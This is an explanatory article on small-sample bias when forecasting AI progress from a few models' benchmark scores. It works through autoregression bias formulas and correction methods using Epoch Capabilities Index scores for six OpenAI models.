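# Estimating trends in AI progress from few training runs: small-sample bias and how to correct it

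## Training runs, gains and regressions on the past

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often extend a trend from the test scores of a few successive models. Many of their tools come from time-series econometrics, the statistics economists use for data such as quarterly output. One common method is to regress a series on its own earlier values. When the series is short, the estimates from this regression are wrong even on average. This error, called small-sample bias, shrinks only as the number of observations grows. An economist may have 200 quarters of data, but an AI forecaster may have only six models from which to estimate whether a large gain from one model predicts a large gain from the next.

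The table below shows such a case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, scored these six OpenAI models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.84 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | 3.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 2.10 |
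| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.63 | 2.41 |

The last gain, 2.41 points, is above the average of the five, which is 1.73. It is unclear whether that should raise the forecast for the next model, partly because the scores themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 alone, 147.33 to 156.34, is wider than the total gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though some of that uncertainty probably shifts all six scores together and so does not affect the gains.

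### What the forecaster observes

A training run is one complete training of a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) include both pre-training, the long first stage on a large body of data, and the post-training that follows. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. OpenAI's staff can learn from those experiments, but outsiders mostly see just the released models.

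Full-scale runs are scarce because they are expensive and slow. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier systems to reach that length around 2027. It also projected a few models above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) in 2025 and more than 200 by 2030, so the shortage may ease for researchers who pool data across developers. A single developer's series may contain fewer full runs than model names, because a company can release several versions built on one base model.

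A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. If one model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly and its successor answers 150, the scores are 65% and 75%, a gain of 10 percentage points. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking progress over long periods because, as Epoch AI notes, they tend to saturate within one to three years. Once the best models reach the top of the scale, their scores can't show further gains. The ECI works around this by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models released years apart can be compared.

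Ordinary least squares (OLS) fits a straight line through pairs of numbers by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical misses. Pairing each gain in the table with the next one gives (−0.16, 3.91), (3.91, 2.10), (2.10, 0.37) and (0.37, 2.41). In each pair, the earlier gain's difference from the average earlier gain is multiplied by the later gain's difference from the average later gain. These products sum to −4.41. The squared differences of the earlier gains sum to 10.19, and dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of −0.43. A gain one point larger was followed, on the fitted line, by a next gain 0.43 points smaller. Without the first pair, however, the slope is −0.08.

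A regression of this kind, with the previous value of a series as the predictor, is a first-order autoregression:

$$y_t = c + \rho\, y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the current value, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the persistence, the share of the previous value that carries over. The innovation, $e_t$, is the part of the current value that the past does not predict. It is called the innovation because it is the new information that arrives at time $t$, according to notes from the University of Western Ontario.

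Suppose gains follow this equation with $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. After a gain of 4 points, the predicted next gain is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. If the next model gains 5 points, the innovation is 5 − 3 = 2 points.

### Three regressions on the same scores

Penn State's *Time Series Basics* distinguishes models that relate a series to its own past (autoregressions) from ordinary regressions on a time index. AI forecasters use both, and they apply autoregressions to either scores or gains. The coefficients of these three regressions mean different things. The last column of the next table gives OLS estimates computed from the six OpenAI scores (Epoch AI did not compute them).

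| Regression | Positive coefficient | Zero | Negative coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on previous score | High scores follow high scores; below 1, departures from the average fade, and at 1 they last | Scores scatter around a fixed average | Scores alternate above and below the average | 0.93 |
| Gain on previous gain | Large gains tend to follow large gains | The last gain does not help to predict the next | Small gains tend to follow large ones | −0.43 |
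| Score on calendar date | Scores rise over time | No trend | Scores fall over time | 13.2 points a year |

Only the middle row is directly relevant to the forecaster's question. Any steadily rising series produces a coefficient similar to the 0.93 in the top row, so that value does not by itself show strong momentum. For example, six scores that climbed by exactly 2 points each time would give a coefficient of exactly 1.

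The coefficient of score on past score and the coefficient of gain on past gain need not have the same sign. In a random walk with drift, each score equals the last one plus a constant step and an unpredictable innovation. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive models* identifies this as the case where the coefficient of score on past score is 1. The coefficient of gain on past gain is 0, because each gain is the same constant plus a new innovation. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* describes the version without drift, where past data hold no information about the direction of future movements. With drift, the forecaster knows the likely direction but learns nothing from the size of the last gain.

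If scores instead follow a straight line with independent noise, a model that lands one point above the line raises its own gain by one point and lowers its successor's by one. The true coefficient from regressing each gain on the previous one is therefore −0.5. This negative coefficient does not indicate a slowdown, because the underlying rate of progress is constant.

The regression on date estimates the average speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier, the best score that any developer has reached, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 13.2 points a year for the six OpenAI models. A forecaster can also let the slope change at some date, as Epoch AI did when it found a 90% acceleration in April 2024.

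Dates also matter to the autoregressions. Utrecht University's *Autoregressive models* introduces the first-order model for measurements at equal time intervals, but the gaps between the six OpenAI releases range from 28 to 98 days. An autoregression on these releases treats every gap as one equal step, so its "last gain" may represent four weeks of work or fourteen.

### Why the previous score is only predetermined

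OLS is unbiased under a condition that autoregressions cannot meet. The condition concerns how the predictor relates to the innovations, and econometricians distinguish two cases:

- A strictly exogenous regressor is unrelated to the innovations at every date, past, present and future. Formally, $E[e_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_T] = 0$.
- A predetermined regressor is unrelated to present and future innovations, but past ones may have shaped it. Formally, $E[e_t \mid x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots] = 0$.

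*Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* (Mikusheva and Sølvsten, 2023) calls the weaker condition "weak exogeneity", and Kripfganz's *xtdpdgmm* lists "predetermined" as a synonym.

Calendar time is strictly exogenous because a surprisingly strong model does not affect it. A model's strength may affect its release date, however, if the developer holds back weak models, and then even the regression on date needs more care. *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025) uses a school programme as an example of a predetermined regressor. A pupil's results this year may affect whether the pupil is eligible or wants to take part next year, so participation depends on past surprises in the results. Compute spending could behave the same way in AI if an unexpectedly good model brings in the money for a larger successor.

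When the predictor is the previous value, the equation itself contains this feedback. In the earlier example with $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the model gained 5 points against a prediction of 3, an innovation of 2. That gain of 5 is the predictor for the following model, so the forecast is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. Had the innovation been zero, the predictor would have been 3 and the forecast 2.5. The previous value always depends on the innovations that produced it, but it is called predetermined if it is unrelated to future ones, as it can be.

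This matters because OLS uses the whole series at once. It divides by the spread of the predictor over the series and, when the equation has a constant, first subtracts the predictor's average over the series. Both quantities contain later scores, which contain today's innovation. So although the previous score is unrelated to today's innovation, the version of it that OLS uses is related. Mikusheva and Sølvsten describe the same mechanism for regressions with many control variables, where removing the influence of the controls mixes up the timing of the observations. In 1954, Kendall and, separately, Marriott and Pope published an approximate formula for the resulting bias in the autoregression with a constant, as Kiviet and Phillips (2009) recount in *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias*.

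### Bias and sampling error

An estimate can be wrong because of sampling error or bias, which need different remedies. Sampling error makes estimates vary from one sample to another, some above their average and some below. Bias is the difference between that average and the true value.

A simulation in lecture slides from the University of Oslo shows that the bias shrinks as the series gets longer. The lecturer generated 1,000 series at every length from 10 to 100 observations, using an autoregression with a true persistence of 0.5 and no constant, and estimated the persistence of each with OLS. The estimates averaged about 0.44 at length 10, which is 0.058 too low, and were 0.008 too low on average at length 100.

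For a forecaster with one series of ten observations, sampling error matters far more than a bias of 0.058, since the usual large-sample formula puts the standard deviation of a single estimate at about 0.27. Averaging 1,000 such estimates reduces the standard deviation to below 0.01, but the average is still 0.44, so averaging removes nearly all of the sampling error and none of the bias. Longer series reduce both. Forecasters normally must also estimate a constant, which makes the bias larger than in this simulation.

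The sampling error is very large with only six OpenAI scores. The conventional 95% interval around the coefficient of −0.43 runs from about −2.4 to 1.6, which is consistent with strong momentum, no momentum, or strong alternation. The interval also doesn't account for bias.

### More tasks are not more training runs

One way to get more data points is to look at separate tasks instead of one combined score. A 2022 forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, compared gains across dozens of tasks. Gwern, an essayist who writes about machine learning, objected in the comments: "You don't have 'n = 62', you have 'n = 1'." He added that splitting the tasks into their individual questions would not increase the sample to 100,000. The post's author replied that the division into tasks is fairly natural, since questions within a task resemble each other much more than questions picked at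 random.

The reply is partly right. Sixty tasks do provide information about how tasks differ, such as whether some are consistently easier to improve on, but very little about how training runs differ. A run with more mathematics in its data may improve performance on every mathematics task at once, and a botched run may reduce performance on all sixty.

For example, suppose each new run shifts the gains on all tasks by a common amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each task adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average gain over 60 tasks then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With 6,000 tasks it is 2.0, and adding more tasks cannot reduce it below 2. Averaging four independent runs on the original 60 tasks reduces it to 1.1.

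The data can therefore take two shapes, which need different methods. Here $T$ is the number of usable successive observations and $N$ is the number of tasks or other units.

A single short series has $N = 1$ and a small $T$. The six ECI scores are such a series. They form five pairs of consecutive scores, so regressing score on previous score has $T = 5$. They yield five gains, which form four consecutive pairs, so regressing gain on previous gain has $T = 4$.

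Scoring many tasks on a few models produces what *How to do xtabond2* (Roodman, 2009) calls a "small T, large N" panel. Econometricians usually meet such panels in surveys of many people or firms over a few years. Sixty tasks scored on four models yield three gains per task, and so two pairs of consecutive gains, which makes $N = 60$ and $T = 2$. A task effect, which is a constant specific to each task, allows for lasting differences between tasks, but the regression must then estimate sixty constants from two observations each. Each task is in effect a very short series with its own small-sample bias, and averaging over sixty tasks does not cancel these biases because they point the same way.

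## What theory says about the bias in one short series

Suppose each new model brings either a large gain or a small one, with equal probability, and no gain has any influence on the next. A forecaster who has seen four gains regresses each on the one before it, using three pairs. The true coefficient is 0. If +1 stands for a large gain and −1 for a small one, the sequences that start with a large gain give these slopes:

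| Four gains in order | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| large, large, small, large | −0.5 |
| large, large, small, small | 0.5 |
| large, small, large, large | −0.5 |
| large, small, large, small | −1 |
| large, small, small, large | −0.5 |
| large, small, small, small | 0 |

The average slope is −1/3. Sequences that start with a small gain mirror these and give the same slopes. When the first three gains are alike, the predictor never varies, so the slope can't be estimated. A forecaster who ran this regression for many developers would wrongly conclude that small gains tend to follow large ones.

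The forecaster doesn't know the true average gain, so OLS estimates it from the same few gains. Deviations from an average estimated this way sum to zero. If one gain is above the average, the others, including its neighbours, must on average be below it.

For independent gains, this makes the bias exactly −1/T, whatever distribution the gains come from. The products of all T(T − 1) ordered pairs of different deviations sum to minus the sum of the squared deviations. OLS uses T − 1 of those pairs, which on average contribute 1/T of that total. The last gain is never a predictor and contributes nothing on average. The six OpenAI models give four pairs of gains, so T = 4 and unrelated gains would produce an average slope of −0.25, more than half of the −0.43 in the data.

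### The estimation error as a ratio

When the past does matter, the bias has a further cause. Take the first-order autoregression $y_t = c + \rho y_{t-1} + e_t$, where the innovations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. OLS estimates the persistence as

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_{t-1}-\bar y)\,y_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_{t-1}-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the $T$ previous values, $y_0$ to $y_{T-1}$. Substituting the model for $y_t$ isolates the error. The constant drops out because the deviations sum to zero, and the term in $\rho$ reduces to $\rho$ itself:

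$$\hat\rho - \rho = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_{t-1}-\bar y)\,e_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_{t-1}-\bar y)^2} = \frac{N}{D}$$

Because the previous values are only predetermined, this ratio generally does not average zero, for two reasons.

**The estimated mean contains later innovations.** The numerator splits into two sums:

$$N = \sum y_{t-1}e_t - \bar y\sum e_t$$

The sum of the products $y_{t-1}e_t$ averages zero because each previous value is unrelated to the innovation that follows it. The term with $\bar y$ has a nonzero average because $\bar y$ includes values that depend on the innovations. With $T = 3$, for example, $\bar y = (y_0 + y_1 + y_2)/3$, where $y_1$ contains $e_1$ and $y_2$ contains $\rho e_1 + e_2$. The product $\bar y \sum e_t$ therefore averages $\sigma^2(2+\rho)/3$, and $N$ averages $-\sigma^2(2+\rho)/3$.

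In a longer series, each innovation adds $1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots$ to the sum of later values, which approaches $1/(1-\rho)$ if $\rho$ is below 1. So $N$ averages about $-\sigma^2/(1-\rho)$. The variance of a stationary series (one that fluctuates around a fixed mean with a constant spread) is $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$, so $D$ averages about $T\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$-\frac{1-\rho^2}{T(1-\rho)} = -\frac{1+\rho}{T}$$

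**The numerator and denominator move together.** Suppose $\rho$ is positive and the current score is above average. A positive innovation increases $N$ and pushes the series further from its average, where it stays for a while, so $D$ grows too. A negative innovation pulls the series back towards its average and reduces both. OLS therefore divides positive values of $N$ by a larger $D$ than it does negative values. For instance, if $N$ is 2 when $D$ is 12, and −2 when $D$ is 8, the errors are 0.17 and −0.25. Their average is −0.04, even though $N$ averages zero.

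Marriott and Pope handled this with a second-order Taylor expansion of a ratio around the means of its two parts, as Liu-Evans (2010), in *An alternative approach to approximating the moments of least squares estimators*, explains. Applied to $N/D$, and without terms that shrink faster than $1/T$, the expansion is

$$E\left[\frac{N}{D}\right] \approx \frac{E[N]}{E[D]} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,D)}{E[D]^2}$$

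The covariance is about $2\rho T\sigma^4/(1-\rho^2)^2$ and the squared mean of $D$ is about $T^2\sigma^4/(1-\rho^2)^2$, so this last term is $-2\rho/T$. Adding the part from the estimated mean gives the formula of Kendall and of Marriott and Pope:

$$E[\hat\rho]-\rho \approx -\frac{2\rho}{T}-\frac{1+\rho}{T} = -\frac{1+3\rho}{T}$$

Marcet and Jarocinski (2020) trace the discovery of the bias to Quenouille in 1949 and Hurwicz in 1950, a few years before the 1954 papers. Those papers were about the serial correlation coefficient (the correlation between a series and its own earlier values) rather than the OLS estimate, but Kiviet and Phillips note that the two biases are equal up to terms of order $1/T$.

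### What a constant and a trend cost

AI scores usually rise, so a forecaster may want to add a time trend to the autoregression, but this increases the bias. The proof in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR* (van Giersbergen, 2004) separates the bias due to the lagged value from the bias due to the constant and trend. The lagged value contributes $-2\rho/T$ in every case. A constant contributes $-(1+\rho)/T$, and a constant with a linear trend contributes twice that. Van Giersbergen adds, without giving the proof, that including a quadratic trend as well brings the contribution to three times that of the constant alone.

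The next table applies these formulas to $\rho = 0.5$ and $T = 10$. Its last column gives biases that Kiviet and Phillips found by simulating 500,000 series per case, each starting at its mean.

| Estimated along with ρ | Approximate bias | Formula at ρ = 0.5, T = 10 | Simulated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mean known) | −2ρ/T | −0.10 | −0.080 |
| Constant | −(1 + 3ρ)/T | −0.25 | −0.260 |
| Constant and linear trend | −(2 + 4ρ)/T | −0.40 | −0.424 |
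| Constant, linear and quadratic trend | −(3 + 5ρ)/T | −0.55 | |

Each extra term in the regression lowers the average estimate of persistence by another $(1+\rho)/T$, even if the true trend is zero. A line fitted to the whole series follows the slow movements that are evidence of persistence. OLS removes these movements, so the remaining deviations switch sign more often than the true ones. With ten pairs and a fitted trend, a true persistence of 0.5 is estimated on average as roughly 0.1.

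Leaving the trend out doesn't solve the problem if the scores do rise, because the regression then treats the steady rise as persistence, as in the coefficient of 0.93 for the six OpenAI models. Including the trend leads to the opposite error, where persistence is treated as trend, so the forecaster has to choose between the two.

The doubling seems to hold far outside the conditions of the proof. In van Giersbergen's simulations, with 50,000 series at each setting and $T$ of 25, 50 and 100, the constant and trend together added about twice the bias of the constant alone, even for $\rho$ close to 1. The formulas also don't depend much on the starting value or the shape of the innovations' distribution. Kiviet and Phillips show that the starting value has no effect on the $1/T$ term of the bias with a constant. Liu-Evans finds the same $-2\rho/T$ for innovations that are skewed or have heavy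 tails, at least when the mean is known. So the occasional breakthrough model does not by itself invalidate the approximation.

Most forecasters will at least estimate a constant. For that case the formula gives these biases:

| True ρ | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.185 |

With five pairs, a true persistence of 0.5 gives an average estimate of about zero. With ten pairs, a true persistence of 0.9 gives an average estimate of about 0.53. An estimate of 0.53 implies that a surprise fades by half after about one model, when it actually takes between six and seven.

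The bias is also large relative to sampling error. At $\rho = 0.5$ and $T = 10$, it nearly equals the standard deviation of a single estimate, about 0.27.

The bias shrinks as $\rho$ falls below zero, reaches zero at $\rho = -1/3$, and is positive for lower values. A forecaster who suspects that gains alternate strongly between large and small therefore can't assume that the estimate is too low.

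Some statisticians would question whether the bias matters for a single series. Marcet and Jarocinski contrast an econometrician who adjusts an estimate near 1 upwards with a Bayesian who regards the OLS estimate as a good summary of the sample. With a flat prior, meaning that every value of $\rho$ is equally plausible in advance, the Bayesian's posterior distribution is centred on the OLS estimate. This is consistent with the bias, which is an average over all the series that a given $\rho$ could produce, because the posterior is a distribution over the values of $\rho$ that could have produced the observed series. But I would not find a flat prior reassuring with six scores, since it makes a persistence of 1.5 as plausible as 0.5 and there are too few data to correct that.

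### Near a persistence of one, and at very small T

Kendall doubted his formula when $\rho$ is close to 1. His derivation replaced a finite sum $1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots$ with the infinite one, which is reasonable only if the effects of surprises fade within the sample. At $\rho = 0.99$ the infinite sum is 100, but with ten observations the finite sum has at most ten terms of about 1 each.

The table below compares the formula with the actual bias when the OLS regression includes a constant. The values for $T$ of 10, 25 and 50 come from simulations by Kiviet and Phillips at $\rho = 0.99$. The value for $T = 3$ is exact and assumes a random walk without drift ($\rho = 1$) and with normal innovations.

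| T | Formula | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.33 | −0.87 |
| 10 | −0.397 | −0.414 |
| 25 | −0.159 | −0.194 |
| 50 | −0.079 | −0.103 |

The formula overstates the bias at three pairs, is about right at ten, and understates it by almost a quarter at fifty. It probably overstates the bias for an AI forecaster with five pairs, so the −0.74 in the earlier table is best read as "very large" rather than as a precise figure.

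The exact value at $T = 3$ takes only a few lines. Let $a$ and $b$ be the first two innovations. The third has no effect on the average, and the rest of the estimation error is

$$-\frac{2a^2+b^2}{2(a^2+ab+b^2)}$$

This is negative for every $a$ and $b$. Its average over normal innovations is $-\sqrt{3}/2$, or about −0.87, so when the true persistence is 1, the average estimate is about 0.13.

Adding more terms to the approximation can make it worse. Kiviet and Phillips derived the next term, of order $1/T^2$, which has $1-\rho$ in its denominator. For series that start at their mean, with $T = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the longer formula gives a bias of −0.93, while the simulated bias is −0.40. At $\rho = 0.99$ it gives −7.2. When the regression includes a trend, the simple formula understates the bias for $\rho$ near 1. At $\rho = 0.99$ and $T = 10$, it gives −0.60, but the simulated bias is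 −0.72, so the average estimate is about 0.27.

If the mean is known and the series is stationary, the bias in the estimate of $\rho$ falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. The formula $-2\rho/T$ wrongly gives $-2/T$ in this limit, but Mudelsee (2001), in *Note on the bias in the estimation of the serial correlation coefficient*, derives a version that correctly gives zero. A stationary series with $\rho$ near 1 typically starts far from its mean, and its slow return allows a quite precise estimate of $\rho$. This result is little help in AI forecasting because nobody knows the mean in advance.

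Exact results exist for the simplest cases. Hurwicz worked on $T = 3$ in 1950, and Le Breton and Pham (1989), in *On the Bias of the Least Squares Estimator for the First Order*, give an exact formula for a series that starts at zero and has a known mean of zero. An even smaller case is possible by hand. For three scores, and so two pairs, from a stationary series with normal innovations and a known mean of zero, the bias is

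$$E[\hat\rho]-\rho = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2\rho}-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

For small $\rho$, this is a loss of a quarter of the true value. At $\rho = 0.5$ the bias is −0.12, whereas $-2\rho/T$ gives −0.50. If the regression includes a constant, the bias is undefined for two pairs with normal innovations. The fitted line passes through both points, so its slope is the ratio of the second change to the first. That ratio has no finite average because the first change can be arbitrarily close to zero.

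The formula with a constant applies to series that fluctuate around a fixed mean, so rising scores need separate treatment. In a random walk with drift, the steady rise spreads out the previous scores and makes $D$ much larger. If the average gain equals the standard deviation of the gains, which is roughly true of the six OpenAI scores, then with five pairs $N$ averages $-2\sigma^2$ and $D$ averages $14\sigma^2$, of which $10\sigma^2$ comes from the drift. The ratio of these averages suggests a bias of roughly −0.14, far smaller than the −0.80 from the formula. Adding a trend to the regression removes this reduction in bias, because OLS then subtracts the rise before it measures the spread.

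### Accelerating series

A persistence above 1 describes one kind of accelerating progress. If $\rho$ is 1.2 and there are no surprises, each gain is 20% larger than the one before. Econometricians call such a series explosive.

Le Breton and Pham describe the OLS error in large samples when the mean is known. For $\rho$ below 1, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and follows a normal distribution. At exactly 1, it shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Above 1, it shrinks much faster, in proportion to $\rho^{-T}$, because the latest values are much larger than the earlier ones and reveal the growth factor almost directly. At $\rho = 1.5$ and $T = 10$, the large-sample result implies that half of all estimates fall within about 0.02 of the true value. The limiting distribution in this case is Cauchy, which is symmetric but has such heavy tails that it has no average, so the median error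 is a more useful guide than the bias.

This benefit doesn't extend to mild acceleration over a few models. With $\rho = 1.05$, a surprise grows by only 28% over five steps, and the series is hard to distinguish from a random walk. The downward bias near $\rho = 1$ probably still applies, so an estimate slightly below 1 is weak evidence against acceleration.

### When the predictor is a different variable

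A forecaster may also want to predict one variable from the past of another, such as the next gain on a coding benchmark from the current level of general capability. Stambaugh analysed this kind of regression for stock returns in *Predictive Regressions* (1999). The model has two equations:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad x_t = \theta + \rho x_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $x$ is the predictor, $y$ is the outcome, and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are their innovations, which may be correlated with each other. Stambaugh's result is

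$$E[\hat\beta]-\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}\,\bigl(E[\hat\rho]-\rho\bigr)$$

*Predictive Regressions* (Amihud and Hurvich, 2004) confirms that when the innovations are jointly normal, the slope's bias is exactly $\varphi$ times the bias in $\hat\rho$ at any sample size, where $\varphi$ is the covariance of $u$ and $v$ divided by the variance of $v$. This is because $u_t$ equals $\varphi v_t$ plus a remainder that is independent of the whole predictor series and so causes no bias. The $\varphi v_t$ part adds exactly $\varphi$ times the error in $\hat\rho$ to the slope estimate. Only the bias in $\hat\rho$ needs an approximation, and with Kendall's formula the slope's bias is about $-\varphi(1+3\rho)/T$.

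If the two innovations are uncorrelated, the slope is unbiased however persistent the predictor is. If they are negatively correlated, the bias is usually positive. The standard example is predicting stock returns from dividend yields, because a jump in a share's price raises its return and lowers its dividend yield at the same time. Amihud and Hurvich regressed monthly returns on the previous dividend yield from May 1963 to December 1994 and obtained a slope of 3.05, which their correction reduced to 2.08. So the bias can be substantial even with more than 30 years of monthly data, if the predictor is persistent enough.

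In AI the correlation is more likely to be positive, since an unexpectedly strong model tends to do well on many tests at once. For a worked example, let $x$ be a model's capability relative to a trend known in advance, and let $y$ be the gain on a coding benchmark. Suppose that:

- the innovations in capability have a standard deviation of 2 points and those in the coding gain 1.5 points;
- their correlation is 0.6, so their covariance is 0.6 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.8;
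- capability has a persistence of 0.9, and there are ten usable pairs.

Then $\varphi$ is 1.8/4 = 0.45. The bias in $\hat\rho$ is about −0.37, so the bias in the slope is about 0.45 × (−0.37) = −0.17. If an extra point of capability truly adds 0.1 points to the next coding gain, the average estimate is about −0.07. The forecaster would tend to find that more capable models slow progress down, when in this example they speed it up. If the forecaster also had to estimate the trend, the bias in the slope would grow to about −0.25.

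In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) derive a similar bias for outcomes that span several periods. This bias would apply to a forecast of the total gain over the next few models.

The slope takes on the whole bias in the estimate of $\rho$ when the gain comes from the same index as the level. The gain is then $x_t - x_{t-1}$, so $\beta$ equals $\rho - 1$, the two innovations are identical, and $\varphi$ is 1. Suppose the index is a random walk with drift, so that the level has no effect on the next gain. With five pairs and the drift assumed earlier, the estimated slope still averages about −0.14. GPT-5.5 scored 8.63 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, and a slope of that size would lower the predicted gain by about 1.2 points over that range. The average gain in the series was 1.73 points, so most of it would seem to disappear as capability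 rose, even though progress had not slowed.

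## Corrections for one short series and their record in simulations

The small-sample bias depends on T, the number of usable pairs, and on the true persistence ρ. The forecaster knows T but not ρ, which the regression is meant to estimate. Econometricians have several ways around this circularity, and five of them appear below as procedures. Most of them reduce the bias but increase the sampling error, and with only a handful of models the added error can outweigh the reduction in bias.

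### Solving Kendall's formula

When the regression includes a constant, OLS estimates average about $\rho - (1+3\rho)/T$. The simplest correction treats the estimate in hand as if it were this average and solves for ρ:

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{T\hat\rho + 1}{T-3}$$

Amihud and Hurvich note that Kothari and Shanken used this expression in 1997 in a study of stock returns. If ten pairs give an estimated persistence of 0.4, the corrected value is (10 × 0.4 + 1)/7, or 0.71. The correction raises the estimated share of a surprise that remains after two further models from 16% to about half.

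Many researchers calculate the bias as if the estimate were the true value and add it back, which gives 0.4 + 2.2/10 = 0.62. This corrects too little because 0.4 is too low, which makes the calculated bias too small. Amihud and Hurvich therefore repeat the step once, calculating the bias at 0.62 and adding that to 0.4. With further repetition, the result converges to 0.71.

| Correction | Result for an estimate of 0.4, T = 10 | Sampling error multiplied by |
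|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1 |
| Bias calculated once | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| Bias calculated twice | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Formula solved for ρ | 0.71 | 1.43 |

The last column follows from the solved formula, where T is fixed and only $\hat\rho$ varies from sample to sample. The correction therefore multiplies the standard deviation by T/(T − 3). With ten pairs and a true persistence of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from about 0.27 to 0.39. The factor is 2.5 at five pairs and 4 at four pairs. At three pairs the formula has no solution.

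Rewriting the correction shows what it does to any estimate:

$$\tilde\rho + \tfrac{1}{3} = \frac{T}{T-3}\left(\hat\rho + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

The correction pushes every estimate away from −1/3, the value at which the bias is zero. Any estimate above (T − 4)/T ends up above 1, and that threshold is only 0.6 with ten pairs and 0.2 with five. For the six OpenAI scores, the correction turns 0.93 into 2.83, which would mean that any departure from the average nearly triples with each new model. This result isn't credible, because the formula doesn't apply to rising scores.

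### Quenouille's jackknife

Quenouille's method, published in 1956, needs no formula for the bias. It relies only on the bias being proportional to 1/T. The forecaster estimates the persistence from the whole series, then from each half separately, and combines the results:

$$\hat\rho_J = 2\hat\rho - \frac{\hat\rho_1 + \hat\rho_2}{2}$$

If the estimate from the whole series has bias b/T, the estimate from each half has bias 2b/T. The jackknife doubles the full estimate and subtracts the average of the two half estimates, so the bias terms cancel. For example, if all ten pairs give 0.4 and the two halves give 0.2 and −0.1, the jackknife estimate is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75.

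A very short series undermines this reasoning, because the bias is no longer proportional to 1/T and the estimates from the two halves become extremely noisy. For the five OpenAI gains, the four pairs of consecutive gains gave a slope of −0.43. Splitting them leaves two pairs in each half, with slopes of −0.45 and −1.18, and the jackknife estimate is −0.05. Solving Kendall's formula gives −0.73. The jackknife thus moves the estimate towards no relationship between gains, while Kendall's formula moves it towards strong alternation. I would trust neither. In the jackknife, the bias can't cancel, because a slope fitted through two pairs has no finite average when the innovations are normal.

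### Andrews's median-unbiased estimator

Andrews proposed in 1993 to correct the bias in the median instead of the mean. A median-unbiased estimator is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true persistence. The forecaster takes a grid of possible values of ρ, simulates many series of the same length as the observed one for each value, and records the median OLS estimate. The corrected value is the ρ whose median matches the OLS estimate from the observed series. If that estimate exceeds the median for ρ = 1, Andrews's method returns 1.

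One table per series length is enough, because the distribution of the OLS estimate doesn't depend on the series' mean or on the size of its innovations, provided that the distance between the first value and the mean scales with the innovations. Jarociński and Marcet (2014) prove this in *Contrasting Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Autoregressions*.

For three scores from a stationary series with normal innovations, the correction needs no simulation. The slope is the second change divided by the first. Successive changes have a correlation of −(1 − ρ)/2, and the median of their ratio equals this correlation. Inverting it gives

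$$\tilde\rho = 1 + 2\hat\rho$$

Suppose the scores are 50, 54 and 53. The changes are 4 and −1, the slope is −0.25, and the corrected persistence is 0.5. But any positive slope gives a corrected persistence of 1, and any slope below −1 gives −1. When the true persistence is 0.5, half of the estimates are too high and half too low, as the definition requires, but 42% are at the upper extreme of 1 and 29% are at the lower extreme of −1.

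If an estimator caps its estimate of ρ at 1, a forecaster cannot use it to tell whether an AI progress series is accelerating explosively, which requires ρ above 1.

Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2021), in *Finite-sample properties of estimators for first and second order autoregressive processes*, developed a related correction that replaces the table with a smooth curve. They simulate series with known persistence and fit a cubic polynomial that maps the estimates to the true values, on a scale that keeps the corrected estimate between −1 and 1. Müller, Specht and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Correction and Machine Learning in AR(1) Estimation*, found that this curve severely overfits when a series has only 10 scores. They instead choose the curve that brings the median corrected estimate close to the true value, and they offer this version for series of 5 to 100 scores.

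### Kilian's bootstrap

A bootstrap lets the data supply the distribution of the innovations. Kilian's version, from 1998, also carries the bias correction into the confidence interval:

1. Fit the autoregression by OLS and keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values.
2. Build an artificial series by drawing residuals at random, with replacement, and feeding them through the fitted equation. Do this a thousand times or more.
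3. Estimate the persistence of each artificial series. The average of these estimates minus the original one measures the bias.
4. Subtract the measured bias from the original estimate. If the result is 1 or more, shrink the correction until the result falls below 1.
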